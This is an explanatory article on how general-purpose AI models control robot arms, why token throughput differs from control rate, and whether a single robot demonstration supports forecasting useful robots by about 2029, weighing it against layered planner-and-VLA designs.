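# Forecasting when AI will do physical work from a single robot demonstration, and why tokens per second are not control steps per second

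## How an instruction becomes movement in a robot arm

General-purpose AI models have begun to move robot arms, and people disagree about how soon this will amount to useful physical work. Much of the argument goes back to one experiment. In September 2026, Robocurve reported that GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had released that month and had not trained specifically to move robots, could pick up a block with a robot arm and put it in a bowl. Robocurve is a public benefit corporation that measures how well AI and robots do real-world tasks, according to Y Combinator's *Robocurve* page. Critics said that the report drew a date of about 2029 from one small task, and that it treated the speed at which a model writes text as the speed at which a controller commands a robot. To judge either criticism, readers need to know something about how the instruction "put the block in the bowl" becomes current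 in a motor.

### From the sentence to the motor

The top-level model interprets the scene. It receives the instruction, one or more camera images and the arm's current state, and outputs where the hand should go. An article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), describes Robocurve's set-up, in which Astra received three camera views at every step, one from above and one from each wrist of a two-armed robot. For each hand, it output a position (x, y, z), three angles and a gripper state. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, used a variant in which the model outputs a displacement in metres from the hand's current position, a rotation and a gripper value between 0 and 1. In both cases, the sentence about the bowl becomes a series of short commands: move above the block, go down six centimetres, close the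 gripper, lift, move across, open the gripper. After each movement, the model receives new images and computes the next command from them.

None of these orders mentions a joint, and an arm can only move its joints. Inverse kinematics (IK) is the calculation that turns a desired hand position into joint angles. Take an arm that moves in a vertical plane and has two rigid links, each 30 cm long, and suppose the hand should end up 30 cm out from the shoulder and 30 cm above it. For links of length $l_1$ and $l_2$ and a target at $(x, y)$, the bend at the elbow $\theta_2$ has to satisfy

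$$\cos\theta_2 = \frac{x^2 + y^2 - l_1^2 - l_2^2}{2\,l_1 l_2}$$

With these numbers the right-hand side is zero, so the elbow bends by 90 degrees, with the upper link flat and the forearm pointing straight up. A second solution has the upper link vertical and the forearm flat, and the software has to pick one. A target more than 60 cm away has no solution. Real arms with six or seven joints need more equations, but the problem is similar. The equations cover only geometry and do not include the block or the bowl. The controller that Zhou and colleagues used rejects motions that break the joint limits, but they warn that this check does not guarantee a collision-free path or a successful grasp.

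Once there is a target angle for each joint, the servos take over. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, a survey of robot learning, describe a cascade of nested loops in which each loop sets the target for a faster one beneath it. The joint servo compares the angle and speed it should have with those it measures, and computes a torque:

$$\tau = K_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) + K_d\,(\dot q_{\text{target}} - \dot q)$$

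Here $q$ is the joint angle, $\dot q$ is its speed, and the two $K$s are gains that an engineer set beforehand. A torque loop converts the result into a motor current, which the motor's driver maintains. The formula is the same whether the hand is touching a bowl or a table top. If the hand meets the table a centimetre before its target, the servo keeps pushing, with a force that depends on the remaining error, until something gives way or a limit trips.

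### How fast each layer runs

The control rate is the number of commands per second that a robot's controller receives or issues, in hertz (Hz), and it varies greatly between layers. The figures below for learned policies (models trained to output robot movements) and for all rows below IK come from Zhang and Deng. For the top row, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.2 to 0.4 Hz for language models answering without a reasoning phase. The row extends down to 0.04 Hz because the median request to Astra took 24.84 seconds in the real-robot trials reported in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026).

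| Layer | What it passes down | Typical rate |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | a target for the hand, written as text | 0.04–0.4 Hz, or one every 2.5 to 25 seconds |
| Learned robot policy, beneath that model or in its place | hand or joint targets | 5–50 Hz |
| Inverse kinematics | joint angles | once per hand target |
| Joint servo | torque | up to 1,000 Hz |
| Torque and current loops | motor current | above 1,000 Hz |

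A joint servo at full speed completes nearly 25,000 cycles in the time Astra, at that median, takes to produce one target. Small hobby systems are structured the same way. In Seeed Studio's guide to a desktop arm, *Embodied Agent Architecture Design for reBot B601 RS Robotic Arm*, a vision-language model identifies the object, a software library solves the IK, and a safety program checks waypoints that arrive at 50 Hz. The system handles stock phrases such as "pick up the red block" with a fixed template.

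The second row of the table covers two kinds of model in the dispute. One is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which has learned from robot data to turn camera images and an instruction into robot motions. Google researchers made the first VLA, RT-2, by training an existing vision-language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). The largest version of RT-2 produced one to three commands a second.

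A world-action model (WAM) is a robot model that jointly predicts how the scene will change and which actions to take. NVIDIA's DreamZero, for example, generates video of the expected future and derives the motion from it. This takes so much computation that DreamZero runs at about 7 Hz on two of NVIDIA's GB200 datacentre processors, according to *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026).

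Some published rates for such models count runs of the model, while others count commands that reach the arm, so they are easy to misread. Truongcao, Nhu and colleagues (2026), in *Threading Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Model Inference in Low-Cost Smart Agricultural Manipulation*, give 3 to 10 Hz for most VLAs and note that industrial arm controllers need inputs at 500 Hz or above. Chiam and colleagues say the fast layer of a robot, which produces movement, runs at hundreds of hertz. These figures probably don't conflict, because one run of a VLA can produce an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, which other software can send to the arm at a higher rate than the model runs. Zhang and Deng give 50 to 300 milliseconds for one run.

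### Tokens, latency and throughput

Astra takes in text and images but outputs only text, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, so it has to give a hand position as written numbers. Language models read and write text in units called tokens, which are roughly word fragments. To produce a token, the model processes the instruction, the images and whatever it has written so far, then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next. A coordinate such as 0.312 can take several of these rounds. A reasoning model may also write hundreds or thousands of tokens of working before the first digit of its answer. The arm can't use that working or an incomplete coordinate.

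Token throughput and latency measure speed differently. Token throughput is the number of tokens generated per second, either for one user or summed over all users of a server. A throughput figure is hard to interpret without knowing which, because a server with a hundred users may generate thousands of tokens per second in total while each user's text arrives no sooner than it would on a less busy server. For a robot, latency is the time from taking an observation to having a usable command.

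Vercel, which routes customers' requests to AI models, lists a latency of 3.4 seconds and a throughput of 47 tokens per second on its *GPT-6 Astra* page. The throughput is evidently for a single stream. The latency seems to have its usual web-service meaning, the wait before a reply begins, which excludes the time to finish the reply. Robot researchers measure a different interval. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) measures from the moment the latest observation is complete to the start of the next action the robot executes, including any read-only tool calls the model makes in between. How much a gain in throughput shortens that interval depends on how many tokens a command needs.

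Chiam and colleagues point out that a robot's late action may no longer fit the situation, because the world changes while the robot waits for the model. In most uses of a language model, a slow answer is only an annoyance, since the text is as correct after thirty seconds as after three.

### Open and closed loops

A person filling a glass at a tap can run the water for four seconds, because that worked last time, and not look. This is open-loop control. In closed-loop control, the person watches the level and shuts the tap as the water nears the rim. This works even if the water pressure changes, which would make the timed method fail, but only if the person looks often enough for the speed of the water. A glass that fills in four seconds will overflow if they look only every ten.

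A control loop is the repeated cycle of sensing, computing a command and moving. A robot arm runs several at once. The joint servo measures and corrects the joint angle up to a thousand times a second. The loop for the block's position closes only when a new image changes the target for the hand, and the number of times this happens per second is the feedback rate. Between two calls to the model, an arm under Astra therefore has closed-loop control of its joints but open-loop control with respect to the block. If somebody nudges the block three centimetres during the wait, the servos will still move the hand accurately to the target set before the nudge.

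This is why a high control rate doesn't show that the model is fast. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), by the research team at the robot company Galbot, also distinguishes the two speeds. A fast controller can keep applying actions while Astra takes far longer to choose the next one.

### Why a block waits and a balancing robot does not

A block on a table stays still, so a command computed from a 25-second-old image of it is still right, and the arm can hold its pose until the command arrives. A slow model makes the task take longer and cost more, but the task can still succeed. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, waiting for the model took up about 90% of each run, and both successful manipulation runs lasted more than an hour. The VLA that Truongcao and colleagues ran on a low-cost industrial arm put a garlic bulb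 in a bowl in 27 to 37 seconds, depending on the software around it. The robot and the task were different, so the ratio between the two times means little.

A robot balancing on legs has no such grace. To a first approximation it is an upside-down pendulum. If its centre of mass sits at height $h$ above the ankles and starts a small distance $x_0$ off the balance point, then without correction the distance grows as

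$$x(t) = x_0 \cosh\!\left(\frac{t}{\sqrt{h/g}}\right)$$

where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity. For $h$ = 0.7 m the time constant $\sqrt{h/g}$ is about 0.27 seconds. A lean of one centimetre becomes 21 centimetres after a single second, by which point the weight is likely to be past the toes and the robot is falling. Berman and colleagues, who tested language models on a simulated humanoid and a simulated four-legged robot, estimated that real-time control of the joints would take roughly 83 Hz, one command every 12 milliseconds. At 0.2 to 0.4 Hz the first correction comes after 2.5 to 5 seconds.

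Experimenters get around this by pausing the simulator between calls to the model. Berman and colleagues did so, and said that many of their direct-control tests would otherwise have failed simply because the models react too slowly. Huxiu describes someone who had Astra set the joint targets of a simulated four-legged robot at 50 Hz, again with pauses, and got about five seconds of walking out of 250 calls. In Galbot's version, a 30-second run also took 250 calls, which averaged 39.86 seconds each, or about two and three-quarter hours in total. Tests like these can show whether a model computes sensible joint commands, but not whether it could keep a robot upright in real time.

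Berman and colleagues expected the gap between paused and real-time performance to be much smaller for an arm bolted to a bench, and they thought a language model could already plausibly control such an arm in laboratory automation or light manufacturing. That seems right, but whether a robot can wait for the model also depends on its low-level controller and its task. Their four-legged robot could wait once they gave it a pretrained walking policy, which kept it on its feet while the language model only sent speeds and directions. Some tasks leave an arm no time to wait. Zhang and Deng give the example of catching a flying toy, which lands before a slow robot has worked out where it is.

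Even moving the block to the bowl can require a fast response. The block stays put on the table, but it can slip once it is in the gripper. According to Zhang and Deng, a person's grip corrects for a slip by reflex within about 75 milliseconds, faster than any correction based on sight. With a latency of 25 seconds, the robot's first command that accounts for the slip arrives long after the block has hit the table.

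## The experiment with GPT-6 Astra and the case for a date near 2029

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within three days Robocurve had published results from running it on a real robot. *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026), a summary of the results on a web-hosting company's blog, describes the robot as a pair of I2RT YAM arms, each with six joints and a two-fingered gripper. Inverse kinematics (IK) software converted Astra's commands into joint positions.

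Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts at putting a red block in a bowl, Huxiu reports. In another task, the arm had to pick up a round puzzle piece by its central knob and fit it into a circular slot, and Astra succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts. Claude Fable 5.1, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, did no better with the puzzle. Blanco says both models got stuck at the last step, lining up the piece with the slot.

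| | Block in bowl | Puzzle piece in slot |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, successes | 19 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Astra, average cost per run | $0.94 | $1.36 |
| Astra, average time per run | 2.5 minutes | not given |
| Claude Fable, successes | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Fable, average cost per run | $2.12 | $2.18 |
| Claude Fable, average time per run | 6.8 minutes | not given |

Blanco attributes the single success with the block to Fable 5 but the times and costs to Fable 5.1, so the Claude rows may mix two versions of the model.

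Robocurve acknowledged that it ran Astra two days after the other models instead of alternating between them, so a shifted camera or a change in the lighting could have favoured one side. It also acknowledged that the people who scored the runs knew which model they were watching. Both problems would be serious if the results were closer, but they are unlikely to explain a gap between 19 successes and 1. Scorers had little room for bias in judging whether a block was in the bowl, and a change in the lighting would have had to ruin nearly every run.

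The cost per run understates the cost of useful work when a model often fails. Dividing the total cost by the number of successes gives about 99 cents for each block in the bowl and $13.60 for each puzzle piece in its slot. At 2.5 minutes a run, the arm makes 24 attempts with the block in an hour, at a cost of about $23. Many people earn less than $23 an hour and could move 24 blocks in a couple of minutes. Blanco adds, though, that the cost given for Astra may be too high.

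These runs were far shorter than the hour-long runs in the other real-robot trials of Astra. At the pace of those trials, 2.5 minutes would allow six requests, barely enough to reach for a block, grip it, carry it and let go. Robocurve's requests probably took less time.

### The company and its test software

Robocurve is a two-person company. Jay Chooi, its chief executive, was a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, and Aris Zhu, its chief technology officer, worked on robots at Amazon. Their main product so far is Inspect Robots, a free, open-source framework that tests models on robots and keeps full transcripts of what each model did. According to Y Combinator, it worked with 40 VLAs and more than 260 general-purpose models at release. Robocurve could probably test Astra so quickly because much of the software for connecting a new model to the arms already existed.

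Chooi and Zhu had earlier used Inspect Robots to run Fable 5 on YAM arms. They found that it could complete simple tasks and sometimes did better than MolmoAct2, an open-source VLA from the Allen Institute for AI. This seems a little inconsistent with Fable 5's one success in 20 with the block. The earlier tasks may have been easier, or MolmoAct2 may also have done badly on these arms. If Blanco's figure is right, the success rate on one task was 5% with one general-purpose model and 95% with the next, and people who see such a large increase are likely to ask when the robots will be useful.

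When the founders launched the company, before Astra came out, they wrote that the leading AI laboratories were aiming for general-purpose robotics by 2028. A forecast of about 2029 is therefore no more aggressive than the industry's own targets, though companies often miss them.

### From a 2.5-minute run to a year

Critics say that Robocurve got from its test to 2029 by extrapolating token throughput. The general form of such an argument is simple. Suppose a run takes time $T_0$ today, a useful robot would have to finish in time $T_1$, and the whole process gets $g$ times faster every year. Then the wait in years is

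$$t = \frac{\ln(T_0/T_1)}{\ln g}$$

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Robocurve. Astra needed 150 seconds for the block. Suppose a useful robot must do the job in 5 seconds, roughly a person's pace. The system would have to become 30 times faster, and to get there by the middle of 2029 it would have to become about 3.4 times faster each year. If 15 seconds were enough for a customer, the same rate of improvement would give a date in the summer of 2028. The date therefore depends on what counts as useful, which a measurement of Astra can't settle, as well as on how fast the models improve.

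The formula also leaves out every obstacle except speed. That is defensible for the block, where 95% of the runs already succeed, but not for the puzzle piece, where a faster Astra would still fail without more skill. The formula also applies the same speedup to all 150 seconds, although the arm spends some of that time moving.

So the extrapolation by itself is weak. A better argument for expecting useful robots by about 2029 is that general-purpose models are acquiring robot skills as a by-product of other training, and that these skills could reach many robots quickly. This argument doesn't depend on any single trend line.

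### Robot skill without robot training

Robot data is expensive. According to Huxiu, OpenAI once closed its robotics team because of the cost. If a model can learn the skills that robot data teaches from the text, images and computer work that AI companies train on anyway, the shortage of robot data matters much less, and robots benefit from money spent for other purposes.

Astra is the best evidence for this so far. According to Williams, people became interested in using it to control robots after OpenAI showed it modelling a car transmission in a 3D design program. They wondered whether a model with that much spatial skill could also guide an arm. Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, gave Astra a cheap robot arm (about $150), some paintbrushes and a reference picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. After five attempts, the painting was, in Williams's judgement, astonishingly good.

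Wenli Xiao's group at Carnegie Mellon University filmed a person doing a new task, gave the video to Astra, and had it carry out the task with a robot arm. Astra succeeded on the first try, according to Huxiu. Xiao calls this "physical ICL", after in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without further training. If this works reliably, teaching a robot a new job could take one video, whereas a VLA's developers might have to collect demonstrations and retrain the model.

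Demonstrations of this kind are selected for success, so Astra's ranking on RoboDojo, a benchmark for robot-control models, is stronger evidence. Astra briefly held first place there, ahead of MolmoAct2 and π0.5, a specialised model from Physical Intelligence. Williams also says that Astra can give exact positions for the gripper, whereas earlier general-purpose models mostly gave high-level instructions for another model to carry out. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams it was "totally possible" that one large model would do both the reasoning and the movement.

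Anthropic's Project Fetch uses a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, and a series of tasks that lead up to fetching a ball. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 had finished four of them in 9 minutes 35 seconds, about 19 times faster than the fastest human team, which took 181 minutes.

Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. Much of the work in Project Fetch is programming, such as connecting a computer to the robot and getting data from its sensors, and language models had become very good at programming by 2026. But fetching the ball requires the robot to find a moving object, approach it and adjust as it rolls. The result is therefore strong evidence that a general-purpose model can quickly take control of an unfamiliar robot, and much weaker evidence that it can then do anything dexterous. Quick setup still matters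 a lot to the forecast, because the time engineers need to set up each new robot is one of the things that has slowed robotics.

A general-purpose model could also help bring about an early date without moving the arm itself. Lingxiao Guo gave Astra camera footage and motion data from a real robot demonstration. Astra calibrated the cameras, estimated the physical properties of the objects and rebuilt the scene in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where the same motion could be replayed. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to produce simulated environments and training data, which could speed up work on specialised models as well. For this reason, someone who doubts that Astra's successors will ever control robots directly could still find 2029 plausible.

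### One update for every connected robot

In *Robot-Use Agents*, the MIT researcher Phillip Isola (2026) gives the clearest account of how such skills might spread. Language models already use calculators, web search and entire computers as tools. Isola treats a robot as one more tool, with Claude as the "puppeteer" of its body. Researchers used to object that language models were too slow to control robots and didn't understand space or physical cause and effect well enough. Isola thinks these limitations are starting to disappear, and cites demonstrations including Robocurve's test of Astra and the July 2026 experiments by Berman and colleagues.

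He then compares running a robot's AI model on the robot with running it in the cloud. Today's models mostly run on the robot and are customised to that type of machine. Each deployment takes substantial engineering effort, and researchers are still pursuing different kinds of model. A general-purpose model runs in the cloud, on infrastructure that companies have already built for other customers, and isn't tuned to any particular robot. To connect a robot, its maker would only have to issue a software update that lets the model read the sensors and send commands to the motors. The robot would need no new sensors, motors or processors. Improvements to the model would improve every connected robot, and a car might be as easy to control as a factory arm.

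A warehouse might have 200 arms from five manufacturers. Under the present approach, somebody has to adapt a model to each of the five types, test it, and repeat much of the work when a better model comes out. Under Isola's approach, the warehouse needs five software interfaces, and after that it can change models about as easily as an office changes its chatbot. Robocurve's quick test of Astra is a small example of Isola's approach.

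Isola gives no year. He argues mainly about how fast a capability spreads once it exists, and he says that robots controlled by language models still perform far worse than dedicated systems. But the speed of that spread matters a great deal to a forecast, because the date when robots do a large amount of useful work depends on when a system can first do it and how long that system then takes to reach the robots. If the second stage would normally take ten years and cloud control cuts it to one, the forecast date becomes nine years earlier, even if the estimate of what the models can do stays the same.

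The claim that a robot would need only a software update does not hold for every robot, because the update has to provide commands that the model can issue and the robot can carry out. An arm with IK software meets that condition, and so does a four-legged robot that can already walk. A robot without a usable low-level controller would need one first, and the manufacturer must be willing to open the robot's interface. Isola also notes that the owner would presumably have to grant permission, and that hackers might exploit the same connection. These obstacles are real but smaller than designing a new robot brain for each machine.

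Isola concedes more on latency and reliability. A general-purpose model is slow between commands, partly because it takes time to reason and partly because the data has to cross the internet. Faster token generation shortens only the reasoning delay. He also accepts that a robot controlled this way may be less reliable than established robotic systems, which matters most where a mistake is dangerous. He suspects both problems can be overcome, but offers no separate argument for this.

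A headline success rate of 95% can make the reliability problem look smaller than it is. If attempts are independent, the arm puts ten blocks in the bowl without a miss only about 60% of the time, and over a thousand blocks it would miss about 50. A toy block can go back on the table for another try, but a glass or a syringe may break on the first. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams that Astra's abilities had "kind of shocked people" and also that it was currently "not very useful", and both remarks seem right.

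### The pace since September

The optimists care most about how long these weaknesses will last, and they can point to tests much larger than Robocurve's. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, runs a benchmark called Ember-0 on YAM arms like those Robocurve used. It has 16 tasks, and the company repeats each one 30 times, for a total of 480 runs per model. Human reviewers label the failed grasps and collisions. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of the runs on average. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 41.2% two months later, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

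The new model tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, two tasks no AI had completed before on this benchmark. Earlier models had failed all 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt. 量子位 also describes gains on tasks that need some physical reasoning, such as pulling a towel to bring a distant toy within reach or tilting a tray to roll a ball into a bowl. XDOF expects models to do so well on Ember-0 before long that it will no longer distinguish between them.

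This is better evidence of progress than the block, because the tasks are varied and the arms are real. But GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded 95% of the time with Robocurve's bowl, failed four times out of five on the wider set, and even GPT-6.2 Astra fails more often than it succeeds.

The boldest recent forecast is in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Playground evaluates robot-control models and ranks them by their odds of beating π0, an early VLA from Physical Intelligence. The top model's odds rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, after rising 2.4-fold in the year before. General-purpose models now hold the top two places, ahead of every dedicated robot model. Playground credits the acceleration to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

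Odds can exaggerate progress near the top of a scale. By November the leader's odds against π0 were about 104 to 1, and a ninefold rise to that level means the chance of winning rose from 92% to 99%. Playground's count of tasks is easier to interpret. On five benchmarks it has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system could complete at least four times in five rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% by November. Precision tasks, the kind Astra failed at with the puzzle piece, showed no measurable progress in the year to August, but the leader's odds on them rose 21-fold in the next three months.

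Playground calculates that if that pace holds, the top system will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, by late 2027, well ahead of 2029. That is a big assumption, because the pace was measured over three months and comes largely from two models, and the next releases may not bring jumps of the same size. Playground also says that robots are still slow and that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved. Even in its projection, each task takes minutes and costs about $12, slightly less than Robocurve's $13.60 for placing a puzzle piece in its slot.

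## The case against the forecast and for layered systems

In September 2026, critics made five objections to Robocurve's report. They said that it covered one small task with a block, that inverse kinematics (IK) software handled much of the task, and that Robocurve did not compare Astra with VLAs or world-action models. They also said that it mistook token throughput for the control rate, which they call controller throughput, and that it derived a date of about 2029 from a single example. Most of these objections are accurate descriptions, though some are less damaging than they sound. The critics think robots need several specialised models arranged in layers, and that such a system will outperform one model doing everything.

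### How well the objections describe the experiment

Robocurve ran two tasks, not one, but the second doesn't help the forecast much because Astra failed at the puzzle piece in 18 of 20 attempts. Both tasks were small. 量子位 notes that robot models tend to do well at simple grasping and placing, but their success rates drop clearly when a task involves complicated contact, tools or soft objects. Astra's 95% therefore comes from the kind of work that robot models already did best.

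Robocurve relied on IK software, but that software had no information about the block. The Claude models apparently controlled the arms in the same way, and the one that made 20 attempts at the block failed 19 of them, so most of the difference in results must come from the models. VLAs can need the same help. Williams describes RT-2's output as the gripper's position and rotation, which a lower layer also had to convert into joint angles. If relying on such software disqualifies Astra, it also disqualifies RT-2.

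Blanco's account compares Astra only with Claude models, so it shows that Astra beat another general-purpose model, but not whether a VLA would have put the block in the bowl every time in ten seconds. This gap matters because someone who wants a working robot could also choose a VLA. RoboDojo and Playground's index have since filled part of the gap by ranking general-purpose models against dedicated robot models, and the general-purpose models have done well on both. These results support the forecast, but Robocurve didn't have them at the time.

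The objection about throughput applies to the forecast, not the experiment. Blanco reports Robocurve's results in minutes and dollars per run, not as token or control rates. It would be a mistake to assume that the 2.5 minutes will shrink in proportion as tokens per second rise. The critics are right that tokens per second and control steps per second are different quantities. If the 2029 date depends on treating them as the same, as the critics say it does, the objection is fair.

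Robocurve measured Astra once, which gives a level of performance but no rate of change. The annual improvement used to reach the 2029 forecast therefore has to come from other data. Defenders of the forecast now have more data, including XDOF's results for two successive versions of Astra, but those results show a trend in skill, not speed.

### The argument for layers

Researchers were using language models as robot planners before ChatGPT. In April 2022, Williams recounts, Google researchers released SayCan, a system in which a language model broke a request into small steps. To clean up a spill, the robot had to "obtain a rag" and then "navigate to the spill". The model's general knowledge let it rule out a placemat as a substitute for the rag. Other software had to turn "pick up a rag" into movement, and this was the bigger bottleneck.

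The critics still favour this division of labour, mainly because of speed. Albertson (2026), in *astra model*, a post to a hobby robotics mailing list, says that guiding a grasp by video requires processing 30 frames a second, which a cloud model can't do. At the median request time from the hour-long trials of Astra, about 745 frames would go by before one command arrived. Albertson proposes a fast model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) in skills such as standing and grasping. A slower, smarter model, such as the new GPT, would string the skills together.

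Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, made a case similar to Williams's. Shen said Astra would not "just take over everything" in robotics, because it is too slow and doesn't react well enough to sudden changes. It is also far too large to run on board a robot, so a robot would probably still need a small local model in case the internet connection fails.

The models that move robots can be small. The largest version of RT-2 had 55 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and needed four AI chips outside the robot. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) lists NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, which has a version with 3 billion parameters, among current VLAs. A smaller model takes less computation per run, so it can run more often and on cheaper hardware.

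Specialised models may also be cheaper to use. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) introduces Dream-1, a world-action model that the company rents out from $3 an hour, whereas Robocurve's runs with the block cost about $23 an hour. Which model costs less per finished job depends on how often each succeeds. Dream Labs also says that Dream-1 can control a two-armed robot it has never seen, without any demonstrations from that robot, provided the robot has parallel grippers. This claim challenges Isola's argument more directly than anything in the critics' list, because it would mean that a specialised model can move from robot to robot as easily as a general-purpose one.

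### Google's planner and its VLAs

The critics' main example of a layered system is Google's Gemini Robotics 2. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes three models. Gemini Robotics ER 2 ("embodied reasoning") plans the task, Gemini Robotics 2 is a VLA that moves the robot, and Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is a more efficient VLA that runs on the robot itself. The critics and Shen see the on-device model as a backup for when the connection drops. Parada presents it as a model for robots that have to work without a network or can't tolerate network delay, though it could probably serve as a backup too.

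Suppose someone asks a robot to tidy a room. ER 2 receives the request and live video, then works out the steps. It calls a tool from a list the developer has provided, which may include a VLA and a navigation program, and gives it an instruction. The VLA turns the instruction and the camera images into motor commands. Meanwhile, ER 2 keeps processing the video, judges whether the step is finished, then calls the next tool or tries again. Hansen and Xu (2026) say in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model can work out what comes next while the robot is still moving. In the hour-long trials of Astra, the arm stood idle during this planning.

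Parada reports that the VLA also controls the whole body of Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik. When told to put a watering can in a green bin on the bottom shelf, Apollo walked to the table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and put it in the bin. The same VLA can tie knots and seal a ziplock bag using a five-fingered hand that can move in 22 independent ways. Parada concedes that the robots still need to move faster, and gives no success rates, parameter counts or control rates. The announcement is therefore good evidence that Google has chosen a layered system, but weaker evidence of how well it works.

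On-Device 2 also weakens the complaint that VLAs take too much effort to adapt. Parada says it can learn to control a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. At that rate, a warehouse with five types of two-armed robot would need fewer than a thousand demonstrations. That is still more work than writing five software interfaces, but it would take only days.

### Where one layer hands over to the next

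A planner has to recognise when a step has ended, which is still difficult. Hansen and Xu describe a test in which ER 2 sorts video frames into five levels of task progress, each covering 20 percentage points. It got 57.4% right, compared with about 20% for random guessing. In another test, the model had to find the exact moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee into a cup. It scored 91.3%, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. If the cup fills in four seconds, an error of that size is about a quarter of a cup.

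ER 2 outperformed its predecessor, ER 1.6, with real and simulated VLAs, and also when Google replaced the VLA with a human operator. The test with a human helps separate the planner's mistakes from the controller's. A good planner can still work poorly as part of a robot. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey that covers more than a dozen families of such planners, argues that their value has to be visible in the performance of the whole system.

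One recent system that uses Astra as its planner does have such a result. The robotics news site Le Fil Robotique describes it in *Astra peut-il résoudre RoboMME sans exploser le budget ?* (2026). RoboMME is a benchmark of tasks that need memory, such as finding an object that has gone out of sight or repeating a demonstrated sequence in order. Astra looks through stored images of the task so far and chooses the next subgoal, which the VLA π0.5 carries out. After each segment of movement, a third model, a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B with 4 billion parameters, checks whether the subgoal is complete. π0.5 keeps the same instruction and continues to act on new observations until the subgoal is complete or an event in the task calls for a new plan.

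The system succeeded in 79.13% of episodes, almost 35 percentage points more than the best published system that had no access to perfect information. It averaged 3.63 calls to Astra and 80.84 seconds per episode, or one call about every 22 seconds. At the usual rates for learned policies, π0.5 would send the arm roughly 110 to 1,100 commands for each call to Astra. This result is the best evidence so far for the critics' view. Astra is about as slow here as in the hour-long trials, but its slowness matters much less because the arm doesn't have to wait for it before every movement.

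However, a layered system with a strong planner and a well-known VLA can still fail about half the time. Galbot's researchers also combined Astra with π0.5, and the pair succeeded in 48% of attempts on a subset of RoboDojo's tasks, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026). The tasks are different, so the gap between 48% and 79% doesn't show that Galbot's design is worse.

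A badly chosen division between layers can keep the planner from using its strengths. Toropov, writing for the AI data company Toloka, tested several ways of using Astra with a two-armed robot. When Astra controlled the arms directly from what it saw, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at the harder of two object-selection tests, against 30% for a classical control stack. When it had to choose from a menu of predefined movements using text descriptions, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts at the easier test. Direct control needed adjustments for latency and cost about $5 an episode, so it was hardly practical. But the result is evidence against the view that a planner above a set of fixed skills must be the better design. A menu limits the planner to movements defined in advance, and a text description may omit details needed to position the gripper.

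The case for layered systems is therefore strongest when the lower layer is a capable model, such as π0.5, that receives fresh images and can adjust its movements. A menu of fixed movements can't make those adjustments.

### Whether a trained general-purpose model is just a VLA

The critics also argue that if OpenAI trained a future GPT model on robot data and had it output actions, the result would be a VLA. They say its success would therefore count in favor of the approach that general-purpose models were supposed to replace. RT-2 supports this argument, since it began as a vision-language model.

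This distinction matters because the optimists' best argument is that robot skill comes as a by-product of other training. If the newest models owe their skill to robot data, AI companies will have to keep paying for that data, and progress in text, code and computer use won't be enough to improve robots.

Playground suspects that this is already happening, and that companies have fine-tuned GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 specifically for robots. The general-purpose models on Playground control robots by writing code, so their robot ratings should follow their general coding ability. Across 21 language models they mostly do, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, which on Playground's scale means about nine times the expected odds of outscoring a rival. Claude Fable 5.2 rates 190 points higher than predicted, or about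 three times the expected odds. Adjusting for general intelligence as well as coding barely changes either figure.

That is plausible, but the data would look much the same if the new models had become better at spatial reasoning for some other purpose. A coding benchmark is unlikely to measure Astra's skill at 3D design well. Playground says its public results can't identify the cause. Two other new models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3.1 Pro, are close to the old trend, so not all recent models share whatever produced the jump.

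The forecast's defenders can also reply that the label doesn't matter, because a date for useful physical work is a claim about what robots will be able to do. If a GPT planner and a VLA are clearing tables together in 2029, the forecast was right, whoever made the VLA. Epoch AI similarly assesses whichever robot performs each task best, whether that is a humanoid, an arm or a drone.

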